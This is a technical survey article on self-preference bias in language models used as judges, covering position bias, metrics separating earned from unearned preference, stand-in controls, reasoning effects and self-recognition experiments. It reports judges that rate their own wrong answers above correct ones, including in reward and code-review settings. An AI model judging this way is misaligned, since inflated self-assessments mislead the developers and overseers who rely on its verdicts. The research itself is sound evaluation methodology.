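# Self-preference bias in language models that evaluate their own or related outputs

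## How language models are used as judges

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a language model to favour its own output when it evaluates text or code. It became a practical concern once developers began to use models as judges. In this literature, a judge is a language model whose prompt (the text it receives as input) asks it to score, compare or approve a piece of text or code. A judge shows self-preference when it chooses its own output over another's or gives it a higher score, whether or not the output deserves it. Some of that preference may be deserved, so counting these verdicts is not enough to measure bias.

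Language models are used as judges because they cost less than human labellers and often agree with them. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 open-ended two-turn questions, collected answers from six models and recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to say which answers were better. The labellers earned $20 for every twenty questions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged the same answers. On the first turn, counting only cases where both judges named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller 85% of the time, while two human labellers agreed with each other 81% of the time.

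Agreement of that kind makes a judge look somewhat better than it is, because two raters who guess will also agree fairly often. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models from early 2026, and corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the MT-Bench questions, a judge with 85% raw agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48.

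### Where developers use judges

The most visible use is in public leaderboards such as AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, which rank models by a judge's verdicts. According to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), the original Arena-Hard used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers to 500 hard user questions with baseline answers from a different version of GPT-4. Every comparison therefore included an answer from a model closely related to the judge.

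Developers also use judges in training, where the judge's scores serve as rewards and the model is adjusted to produce more of what scores highly. Errors in these scores therefore change the resulting model, rather than only misinforming readers of a leaderboard. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, replaces part of the human feedback with a model's assessments of answers against a list of written principles. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) warns that self-preference could grow when a model learns from its own feedback.

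In self-critique, or self-refinement, one model drafts an answer, comments on the draft and then revises it, so it always judges its own work. In code review, a model reads a proposed change to a program and approves it or sends it back. The same model or a related one may have written the change. Code is useful for research because researchers can test whether it works. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had judges choose between two programs for the same task and then ran test cases to find out which of them worked.

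### Pairs and single scores

Most experiments use one of two formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers under neutral labels, such as "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and names the better one or declares a tie. The standard prompt from Zheng and colleagues lists criteria such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. It tells the judge to give a short explanation before the verdict and to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. In single-item scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. Zheng and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10, while *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 1 to 7 for each of four qualities.

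In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so six models make 15 pairs and twenty make 190. Single scores avoid this, but they can miss small differences that a direct comparison would reveal, and they may shift when the developer replaces the judge. They can also cluster. Two of the ten judges that Chae and colleagues tested, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring numbers for every quality, which makes any preference hard to detect.

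Either format can include a reference answer. This helps most in mathematics, where GPT-4 as a judge sometimes accepted a wrong solution to a problem that it solved correctly when asked separately. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 judgements with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference. GPT-4 wrote the reference itself before seeing the answers it had to judge, so this method depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem.

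Reward models are a related but separate kind of evaluator. A reward model scores each response independently, and the higher-scoring response counts as the preferred one (*JudgeBench*, 2024). Most research on self-preference concerns prompted judges instead.

### Reading a preference from probabilities

A researcher can simply take the verdict that the judge writes out. This loses information, since a narrow choice and an overwhelming one produce the same letter. Language models generate text in tokens (words or fragments of words), and before each token the model computes a probability for every candidate. Panickssery and colleagues instructed their judges to answer with only "1" or "2", and read the preference from the probabilities of those two tokens:

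preference for answer 1 = P("1") / (P("1") + P("2"))

If the token "1" has probability 0.60 and the token "2" has 0.30, with the remaining 0.10 spread over irrelevant tokens, the preference for the first answer is 0.60 / 0.90, or about 0.67.

The same method can make a coarse rating finer. Panickssery and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and averaged the five numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the judge assigns 0.10 to "2", 0.20 to "3", 0.50 to "4" and 0.20 to "5". The written answer would most likely be 4, but the weighted rating is 0.2 + 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.8. To compare this with a pairwise result, they divided the judge's rating of its own text by the sum of that rating and its rating of another model's text. If the judge gives its own summary 3.8 and the other model's 3.2, the result is 3.8 / 7.0, or 0.54, a slight preference for its own.

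### Position bias and the swapped order

Pairwise verdicts depend on which answer comes first. To measure this position bias, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to generate two answers to each of their 80 opening questions, so that the answers were close in quality. They showed each pair to every judge in both orders, with a prompt that included an instruction to avoid position bias. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in 75.0% of cases.

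Swapping the order of two answers is more likely to change a judge's verdict when the answers are similar in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8% of the time when it compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found the same pattern with newer judges and texts that people had already ranked. When GPT-5.4-mini chose the more readable of two school texts, it kept its verdict in 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the human ranking and 66% of the closest pairs. Brocai and Becker interpret most reversals as indecision between texts of nearly equal quality. Studies of self-preference often try to compare answers of similar quality, where order affects verdicts most.

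Newer models are still affected by the order of the answers, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of verdicts for the first position, over both orders, was from one half. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002, Claude Opus 4.6 0.004, GPT-5.4 0.083 and the small Qwen 3 8B 0.192. A judge can score near zero on this measure and still be unstable, because flips towards the first position cancel flips towards the second. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model responses, counts every changed verdict instead. It reports that swapping the order changed 31.40% of verdicts on average across eight judges, and 24.36% for the steadiest of them.

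The direction of position bias also varies. The 2023 judges mostly favoured the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of news summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5 did not give a consistent preference when the order was swapped, and on 794 of them it chose the second position both times. Norman and colleagues measured only a small bias (0.041) in the same model on MT-Bench questions. GPT-5.4-mini's inconsistent verdicts favoured the first text in 97% of cases when it compared school texts for readability, but in only 3% when it compared student essays. A correction estimated on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

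The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and combine the results. For example, a judge comparing its own answer with another model's would see its own answer first in one run and second in the other.

| Order shown to the judge | Preference for its own answer | Preference for the rival's | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | 0.80 | 0.20 | Own |
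| Own answer second | 0.40 | 0.60 | Rival's |
| Both orders combined | 0.60 | 0.40 | Tie, if only verdicts count |

The first position adds 0.20 to the score of whichever answer occupies it. If the experimenter had always placed the judge's own answer first, the result would have been 0.80, combining a preference of 0.60 with a position effect of 0.20. A judge with the same position bias but no preference between the answers would score 0.70 with its own answer first and 0.30 with it second, so the first score alone would look like self-preference. Averaging the two scores gives 0.50, which removes the position effect if position shifts both scores by the same amount.

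Researchers combine the two readings in different ways, and the choice affects what they count as a preference. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the probabilities, which in the example leaves a mild self-preference of 0.60. Zheng and colleagues declared a tie unless the same answer won in both orders. Chen and colleagues also called contradictory verdicts a tie, but if one order produced a winner and the other a tie, they kept the winner. Researchers can also discard every pair on which the judge reversed its preference, but this can remove most of the data. In the experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Meta's Llama 2 in 89%.

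The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training methods that reward a judge for reaching the same verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped, as well as for reaching the correct one. Swapping the order does not address self-preference, because a judge can favor its own answer in either position.

### What "self" means

Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in what they call an empirical sense, meaning that the same underlying model generates the text and evaluates it, under different prompts. The experiments do not assume that the model knows its own work and is partial to it, although words such as "self-preference" and "narcissism" suggest this. In their study, a model first received a news article with instructions to summarise it. In a later, separate prompt, the same model received the article with two summaries, one of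 them its own, and had to choose the better one. The prompt did not reveal who had written the rival summary, and the judge had no memory of having written either.

Under this definition, a model can prefer its own text without recognising it, and experiments are needed to test whether recognition plays any part. The definition also leaves researchers to decide which outputs count as the model's own. Chen and colleagues count only text that the judge model generated, but note that a broader definition would include any output similar to the judge's own. The broader definition would cover text from models related to the judge, such as the GPT-4 version that wrote the Arena-Hard baseline.

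### The first reports, 2023

An early name for the effect was "self-enhancement bias", which Zheng and colleagues borrowed from social psychology. They compared each model's win rate under a given judge with its win rate under human labellers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges that did also favoured some other models. Because the data were limited and the differences small, they wrote that their study "cannot determine whether the models exhibit a self-enhancement bias".

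A few months later Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, reported a more regular pattern in a different kind of evaluator. Their 20 evaluators, built on older models such as BART, T5 and GPT-2, received no request for a verdict. Each one scored a summary by how probable its own underlying model found the wording:

score(h) = Σ wₜ · log p(hₜ | h₍<t₎, S)

Here hₜ is the token at position t of the summary, h₍<t₎ is the tokens before it, S is the source article or a human-written reference summary, and the weights wₜ are normally equal. Liu and colleagues had the models summarise 500 articles from each of two news collections and compared the scores each evaluator gave each model. Evaluators tended to give higher scores to summaries from their own underlying model, especially when size and fine-tuning (additional training on a particular task) also matched. The effect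 was much stronger when the evaluator used the source article rather than a reference summary.

This is weaker evidence about prompted judges than the title suggests. A model generates text by choosing tokens it assigns high probability, so a score computed from those probabilities will tend to favour the model's own text almost by construction. Length was also a confounder, since many of the evaluators gave higher scores to longer summaries.

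Neither study could establish how much of the judges' favour was justified by the quality of the text. That would require a measure of each item's quality that does not come from the judge, and conversation and summarisation have no answer key. Zheng and colleagues had human votes, but a judge may differ from humans for reasons other than self-preference. If it gives more weight to detail, for example, it will favour every model that writes in detail, including itself. A controlled experiment would need to rewrite one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do that. Liu and colleagues had human ratings for only a small set of summaries, which covered few of the models they studied, and called the comparison inconclusive. The models also differed widely in ability, which makes quality hard to hold constant, as Panickssery and colleagues point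 out.

Even a large number of human ratings would not settle every question about self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge that answers a question incorrectly may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer for reasons unrelated to which model wrote it.

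## When preferring one's own answer is a bias

Papers usually call a judge's preference for its own answer "legitimate" when that answer is better than the rival's, and "harmful" (or "illegitimate") when the rival's is better. The raw self-preference rate mixes the two, since it is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer. To separate them, researchers need an independent measure of quality, such as an answer key, test cases for a program or the votes of other models.

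### The bias formula

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and one of the two answers is better each time.

| | Judge picks itself | Judge picks the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's answer is better | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Rival's answer is better | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| All questions | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The judge picks itself 81 times, but a judge that made no mistakes would have done so 70 times. Roytburg and colleagues define bias as the difference between these two rates:

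bias = self-preference rate − true win rate = 81% − 70% = 11 points

Splitting the questions by which answer was better shows where the 11 points come from. Let w be the judge's true win rate (0.70), E the share of its better answers that it picks (66/70, about 0.94) and U the share of its worse answers that it picks (15/30, or 0.50). Then

self-preference rate = w·E + (1 − w)·U

and subtracting w from both sides gives

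bias = (1 − w)·U − w·(1 − E)

The term (1 − w)·U is unearned credit, the 15 votes in 100 that the judge should have given to the rival. The term w·(1 − E) is unrecognised merit, the 4 questions on which the judge rejected its own better answer. The difference between the two terms is again 11 points.

Because the formula subtracts one kind of mistake from the other, a judge can have no bias by this measure and still judge badly. If the judge had picked itself on only 55 of the 70 questions it won, its self-preference rate would have been 70% and its bias zero, but 30 of its 100 verdicts would have been wrong. Most of the research therefore concentrates on U, the unearned rate.

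Papers also differ in how they count earned preference. E measures how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better, which is 94% in the example. Chen and colleagues calculate the share of the judge's votes for itself that went to a better answer, which is 66/81, or 81.5%. That share depends heavily on the rival, because when the rival is almost never right, nearly every vote a judge gives itself is earned, even if it judges carelessly.

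### Tasks with a correct answer

Chen and colleagues measured both earned and unearned preference on three tasks where correctness is easy to check: the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and the programming tasks of MBPP+. Their 11 judges were Qwen2.5 models in five sizes, from 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), four Llama models and two Gemma-2 models. Every judge was compared with the same seven rivals, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, whereas earlier studies had often used different rivals for different judges. To separate the two kinds of preference, the researchers used only questions that exactly one of the two models, the judge or its rival, had answered correctly.

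Models that were more accurate on a task were also more accurate judges of it, with correlations of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. The stronger models also picked their own answers more often, and those answers were mostly correct. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer, that answer was correct 97.3% of the time on MATH500, 84.1% on MMLU and 85.1% on MBPP+. For Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest Llama judge, the figure on MMLU was only 33.3%.

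The same models' unearned rates are less reassuring. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it preferred its own answer in 86.2% of cases on MATH500, 73.5% on MMLU and 62.7% on MBPP+. For Llama-3.2-3B the rates were 32.7%, 30.1% and 44.4%. Chen and colleagues interpret the difference as overconfidence, meaning that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but is less likely to detect the ones it makes. The link between ability and unearned preference was weaker in programming, where Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 65.4% and the larger Llama-3.3-70B had 44.1%.

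The 86% figure is based on few cases. It is an unweighted average over seven rivals, and the rate was 100% for five weak models that seldom solved a problem Qwen2.5-72B had failed. One of these was Mistral-7B. When exactly one of the two models was right, Qwen2.5-72B identified the correct answer 98.8% of the time, so its 100% rate against Mistral-7B can come from at most six of the 500 problems. Against the stronger Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, the rates were 50.0% and 53.3%.

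The rival matters on MMLU too. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one from GPT-4o only 20.7% of the time, and nine of the 11 judges had a lower unearned rate against GPT-4o than their average over all rivals. A correct answer from a strong model may be more convincing. An unearned rate therefore depends on both the judge and the rival, and averaging over rivals gives a handful of unusual cases against a weak model the same weight as many cases against a strong one.

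### Gold labels for open-ended tasks

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one above, replaced the answer key with the majority vote of three other models for open-ended tasks such as translation. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which belonged to the families under test.

Their method starts from a simple model of a verdict. Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's answer and the rival's, and b the extra favour the judge shows its own. The judge then picks itself with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. An unbiased judge would do so with probability σ(δ). The bias score is the average difference:

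bias score = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

In practice this is the win rate the judge gives itself minus the win rate the gold panel gives it, which is the bias formula above with the panel in place of an answer key. The same favour has less effect when the answers are far apart in quality. If b is 0.4 and the answers are equally good, the judge picks itself 60% of the time instead of 50%. If δ is 3, with the same b, the rate rises only from 95.3% to 96.8%. A low score can therefore mean that the judge is fair, or that its answers were so much better or worse than the rival's that favour rarely changed the verdict.

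Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each judged their own answers against the other's on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, while the panel gave it 54.5%, so Qwen undervalued its own answers by 2.2 points. Without the panel, Qwen would have looked slightly biased toward itself, because Llama gave it only 50.0%.

Other judges did favour themselves by this measure, and small models did so most. With Llama-3.1-70B as the rival, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a bias score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B had 2.1. The researchers conclude that larger judges are less biased, which seems to contradict the finding that larger judges have higher unearned rates. The formula explains much of the conflict because it multiplies the unearned rate by the share of questions the judge loses, and a tiny model loses nearly all of them. A judge that truly wins 8% of the time and picks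 at random will give itself half the wins and score 42 points, even though authorship has no effect on its choices. A large model loses less often, so a high unearned rate adds little to its score.

*Beyond the Surface* also reports two changes that lowered the scores. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same attractive or humorous style, the score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training, and from 8.4 to 5.9 for the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations, the models scored 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained separately. Style and training therefore seem to contribute to the preference. Neither result shows how much of it depends on authorship, because both changes also make the two answers more alike.

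The gold labels themselves contain errors, which can make an accurate judge look biased. On 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models, people gave the larger model 63% of the wins and the panel gave it 66%, but they agreed on only 74 of the individual pairs (a kappa of about 0.43). Suppose the judge in the worked example made no mistakes, but the gold labels were wrong on 26% of questions. About 18 of its 70 real wins would be labeled losses, and 22 of its 30 real losses would still be labeled losses. The judge would pick itself on 18 of these 40 supposed losses and appear to have an unearned rate of 45%. Not every mismatch between the panel and people is an error by the panel, though, because people also disagree with each other about which answer is better.

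### Comparing with stand-in answers

A judge may be bad at judging questions it answered wrongly, and an answer key does not remove this problem. The judge may pick its own wrong answer because it is guessing, or because it finds the same mistaken argument convincing whoever makes it. Roytburg and colleagues compare this to a student who cannot solve a problem and is then given it again as a multiple-choice question.

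Their control uses stand-in answers. For each question on which the judge's answer lost to the rival's, they look for other models whose answers also lost to the same rival. They then show the judge a stand-in next to the rival's answer. The question is just as hard as before, but neither answer is the judge's own. If several stand-ins are available, they average the results. The effect of authorship is the excess

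excess = average of [P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks the stand-in)]

In the worked example, the judge picked its own worse answer on 15 of 30 questions, an unearned rate of 50%. If it picks the stand-ins on 12 of the same 30, the rate for stand-ins is 40% and the excess is 10 points. Only 3 of the 15 unearned votes are then due to authorship, because the judge would have made the other 12 mistakes with somebody else's wrong answer too.

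Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, including both of those above, with a total of 37,448 evaluation pairs. Their abstract and the body of the paper word the headline result differently, so the counts here come from the main results table, which lists 54 combinations of a judge and a dataset. In 28 of them, the judge favoured its own losing answers more than it favoured stand-ins, by a statistically significant margin. In 21 the difference was zero or negative, and in the other five it was positive but not statistically significant.

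Across the 50 combinations that remain after excluding the four with news summaries, the judges gave their own losing answers an average probability of 38.8%, which was 4.8 points more than they gave the stand-ins. The paper's claim that poor judging of hard items explains 89.6% of measured unearned preference matches the average percentage reduction over these 50 combinations. That average includes reductions of more than 100%, where judges preferred the stand-ins. In the 28 combinations with a significant excess, the control reduced the measured preference by about 75% on average.

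In the results below for the three tasks with answer keys, each cell gives the average probability the judge put on its own wrong answer, followed by the excess over stand-ins in percentage points.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6% / −5.1 | 18.7% / −12.6 | 28.0% / −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9% / −4.7 | 35.5% / 0.3 | 29.6% / 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.3% / −2.1 | 46.8% / 7.3 | 37.8% / 6.5 |
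| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% / −3.8 | 65.4% / 23.3 | 38.7% / 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.8% / −1.6 | 33.9% / −5.9 | 22.9% / 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7% / 1.4 | 43.2% / 0.9 | 41.0% / 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1% / −1.5 | 53.9% / 2.8 | 50.1% / −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% / 9.4 | 52.8% / 10.3 | 45.0% / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7% / −2.8 | 60.0% / 12.9 | 25.8% / 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1% / 12.4 | 67.6% / 17.1 | 15.3% / 0.5 |
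| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% / 20.0 | 62.0% / 19.3 | 25.8% / 10.3 |

Most of the excess is in the larger Qwen and Llama models. On MMLU it rises with size throughout the Qwen family, from 2.8 points to 19.3, and the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models also have a significant excess. None of the Llama judges has a significant excess on MATH500. On AlpacaEval the excess again grows with size, from −0.2 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 11.9 for Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own losing answers a probability of 49.8% and the stand-ins almost exactly 50%, as if choosing at random. Its high score in *Beyond the Surface* is therefore weak evidence that it prefers its own answers.

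The results for summaries go the other way. On two collections of news articles, GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries probabilities of 49.2% and 47.2%, and GPT-3.5 gave its own 46.8% and 50.0%. Both gave the stand-ins 67% to 70%, so the excess was between −17.8 and −22.8 points. This is more likely because the stand-ins were better than because the judges disfavoured their own work. The stand-ins for GPT-4 came from newer models (Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B), and a summary can lose to the same rival as GPT-4's and still be better than GPT-4's. These figures weaken the case that the original summary experiments found a bias, but they do not establish a bias in the opposite direction.

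### Why the two sets of rates differ

Even before the correction, Roytburg and colleagues often report far lower rates than Chen and colleagues for the same judge and task. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, Roytburg and colleagues report 54.1%, while Chen and colleagues report 86.2%. The rates differ mainly because Roytburg and colleagues average probabilities, while Chen and colleagues count verdicts. If a judge always gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.6, the average probability is 60%, but the judge picks itself in 100% of the verdicts. How results are combined across rivals also matters, since Chen and colleagues give each rival equal weight however few cases it supplies.

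Ties probably widen the gap. Both teams used prompts that let the judge declare a tie, and any probability it puts on a tie can't go to its own answer. Chen and colleagues seem to leave ties out of their unearned rates, since Qwen2.5-3B picked itself in only 1.7% of all its MATH500 comparisons, yet its unearned rate is 57.5%. This would explain why, for example, Qwen2.5-32B's unearned rate on MBPP+ is 50.2% in one study and 15.3% in the other. The excess over stand-ins is easier to interpret than either rate, because both numbers in the subtraction are scored the same way.

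### How well the control works

How well the control works depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble the judge's own failures. Roytburg and colleagues match answers by outcome alone, so a nearly correct answer and a hopeless one both qualify if they lost to the same rival. For a strong judge, this could create an excess unrelated to authorship. The judge's wrong answers may be better argued, and so more persuasive to any judge, than those of the weaker models that supply many of its stand-ins.

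In one of the paper's two relevant checks, the researchers kept only stand-ins that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, so the two texts differed in reasoning and wording but not in conclusion. Averaged over the three tasks with answer keys, the excess was 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, all more than three standard errors above zero. Agreement with their own wrong answers therefore does not fully explain the excess for these judges.

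The other check used only the two stand-in models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B again had an excess of 7.9 points, but Qwen2.5-32B's excess fell to 3.9 and Llama-3.3-70B's to 2.1, neither clearly above zero. Roytburg and colleagues consider both checks consistent with their main method. For most judges they are, since the differences are small and the standard errors large. But if an excess shrinks when the stand-ins are as capable as the judge, some of it may have come from differences in quality. Of these three large judges, only Qwen2.5-72B had a clear excess under both checks.

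Another limit is that strong models fail few questions on easy tests. The MATH500 result for Qwen2.5-72B comes from 20 failed examples, and none of the four larger Qwen models has more than 29. Results against single rivals therefore vary widely. For Gemma-2-27B on MATH500, the excess ranges from 23.6 points against one rival to −36.1 against another. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 54 tests at the 5% level, so it cannot account for all 28, but the ranking of individual judges on MATH500 is not reliable. The datasets used in the other two studies contain hundreds or thousands of failures for most judges.

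On the open-ended tasks, errors in the gold labels carry over into the control. Pairs of the three gold judges agreed with a kappa between 0.60 and 0.68, which shows that they apply similar standards but not that people would share them. If mislabelling affects the judge's answers and the stand-ins equally, the subtraction removes much of its effect. But if the gold judges undervalue a style that only the judge uses, the judge could be right about the quality of its own answers and still have a positive excess.

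Stand-ins from the judge's own family could hide part of the effect. If a judge favours related models, it will also favour their wrong answers, and the control will subtract that favour along with the guessing. In the worked example, some of the 12 votes for stand-ins might reflect this favour, and the excess over unrelated models would then be more than 3. The concern is reasonable, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found same-family preference after adjusting for quality. However, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without stand-ins from the judge's own developer and found only marginal differences. Related stand-ins therefore do not explain why the measured effect shrank so much overall, although an average over many judges could hide a larger change for one judge.

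They also measured how undecided the judges were by entropy, which is 1 when a judge splits its probability evenly between two answers and 0 when it is certain. On questions the judge had failed, its entropy was similar whether it was evaluating its own answer or a stand-in, with a correlation of 0.85 across experiments. This is consistent with the judge's uncertainty coming from the difficulty of the question rather than the presence of its own answer.

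### Reasoning before the verdict

In the experiments above, the judge usually gave its verdict as a single letter or number. Chen and colleagues report that letting the judge reason first helps it find its own mistakes. They compared immediate verdicts, verdicts given after the same model had written a short chain of reasoning, and verdicts from a version of the model with extra training to reason at length. On MATH500, the short chains averaged about 100 to 240 tokens and the long ones about 800 to 1,500.

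| Judge | Task | Immediate verdict | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MATH500 | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MMLU | 76.0% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 73.4% | 68.5% | 61.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP+ | 65.4% | 21.1% | 12.9% |

The unearned rate fell at each step for all five judges on all three tasks, though generally by less on MMLU, where many questions depend on knowing a fact. The last column doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the reasoning-trained versions are different models that wrote their own answers and so failed different questions than those in the other columns.

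Roytburg and colleagues tested short reasoning with the same five base models and found inconsistent effects. On MMLU, the average probability that a judge put on its own wrong answer rose for four of the five. The measure may partly explain this rise, because a judge tends to put nearly all its probability on one verdict after generating an argument for it, which makes averaging the probabilities more like counting votes.

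The excess over stand-ins is a better test, and by that measure reasoning looks somewhat more helpful than their conclusion suggests. When judges reasoned first, the excess was lower than for immediate verdicts in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and task, including all five on MMLU. For Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, it fell from 23.3 points to 9.7. On MATH500, however, it rose for three of the five judges, most sharply for Qwen2.5-14B, from −2.8 to 18.4, though those two figures come from different samples, with 28 failed examples without reasoning and 122 with it. Reasoning first seems to make judges more accurate on questions they have failed. It is still unclear whether it also reduces the part of the preference that depends on authorship, and three of the five judges kept a significant excess on MMLU.

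In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues also report a smaller result about reasoning models. On the gold-label measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning training distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a bias score of 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model of the same size, scored 0.6, but the panel already gave it 92.4% of the wins, which left little room for it to overrate itself.

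### Results with newer judges

The judges in these studies date from 2023 to 2025. Chae and colleagues tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To remove differences in wording, they had each model choose 20 elements for a story from a fixed pool of 200 sentences, and repeat the task 30 times. All ten models then scored the resulting 300 selections without being told which model had made each one. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

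Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than those of other models. On the seven-point scale, the gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6, 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.7, while Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored their own selections significantly lower. Much of this reflected agreement about quality. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. To separate the two, Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the form

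score = constant + β·(own selection) + judge's severity + quality of the selecting model + effect of the particular selection

where β is the extra score a judge gives its own work. With all ten judges, β was 0.18 points. Without the two judges that gave almost every selection the same few scores, it was 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

This is good evidence that a raw gap between "own" and "other" can disappear after accounting for quality. It does not show that newer judges treat text impartially, because the task removed the style and phrasing that might trigger a preference. The estimate of quality also came from the judges' own scores, with no human ratings to check it. When the researchers let the effect vary by judge, they found large differences, so an average near zero may combine judges that favour their own selections with judges that do the opposite.

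*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested as a judge of written answers to medical questions. It compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank other judges give the same answer. Judges ranked their own answers 0.32 to 2.94 places higher than other judges did, and the difference did not track the quality of the answers. The two GPT judges had the largest differences, although their answers came second and fourth in overall performance. The Qwen judges also favoured their own answers, but these were the weakest and almost never won, so counting wins would have missed the preference. Comparing ranks for the same answer controls for its quality, at least as the other judges see it, and for how generously each judge uses the scale. The comparison cannot distinguish a judge's preference for its own work from a preference for the kind of answer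 it happens to write.

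## Whether models recognise their own text, and whether that causes the preference

One possible cause of self-preference is self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own output from that of other models or people. Some experiments test whether a model can pick out its own text from a pair, while others show it a single text and ask whether it wrote it. A model could pass the pair test and still deny writing any text it is shown on its own. Even if it passed both tests, self-recognition might not affect its verdicts when the prompt asks only which text is better.

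The best-known argument that recognition causes self-preference comes from the news-summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues. It has three premises:

1. Models can recognise their own text.
2. Training that raises a model's recognition also raises its preference for its own text.
3. No other factor explains why the two rise together.

If all three hold, models favour their own text at least partly because they recognise it.

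### Picking out one's own text from a pair

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 also summarised each article. For the recognition test, the researchers showed each model the same kind of pair as in the preference test, but asked which summary it had written. The scores are again probabilities averaged over both orders, so chance is 0.5.

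GPT-4 scored 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail, with a reported overall accuracy of 73.5%. The other two models scored between 0.48 and 0.54, close to chance. On CNN/DailyMail, Llama 2 changed its answer on almost every pair when the order of the summaries was reversed. The evidence that models recognise their own text before fine-tuning therefore comes almost entirely from GPT-4.

All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones. Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of the two stronger models, and GPT-3.5 had difficulty distinguishing its own from GPT-4's.

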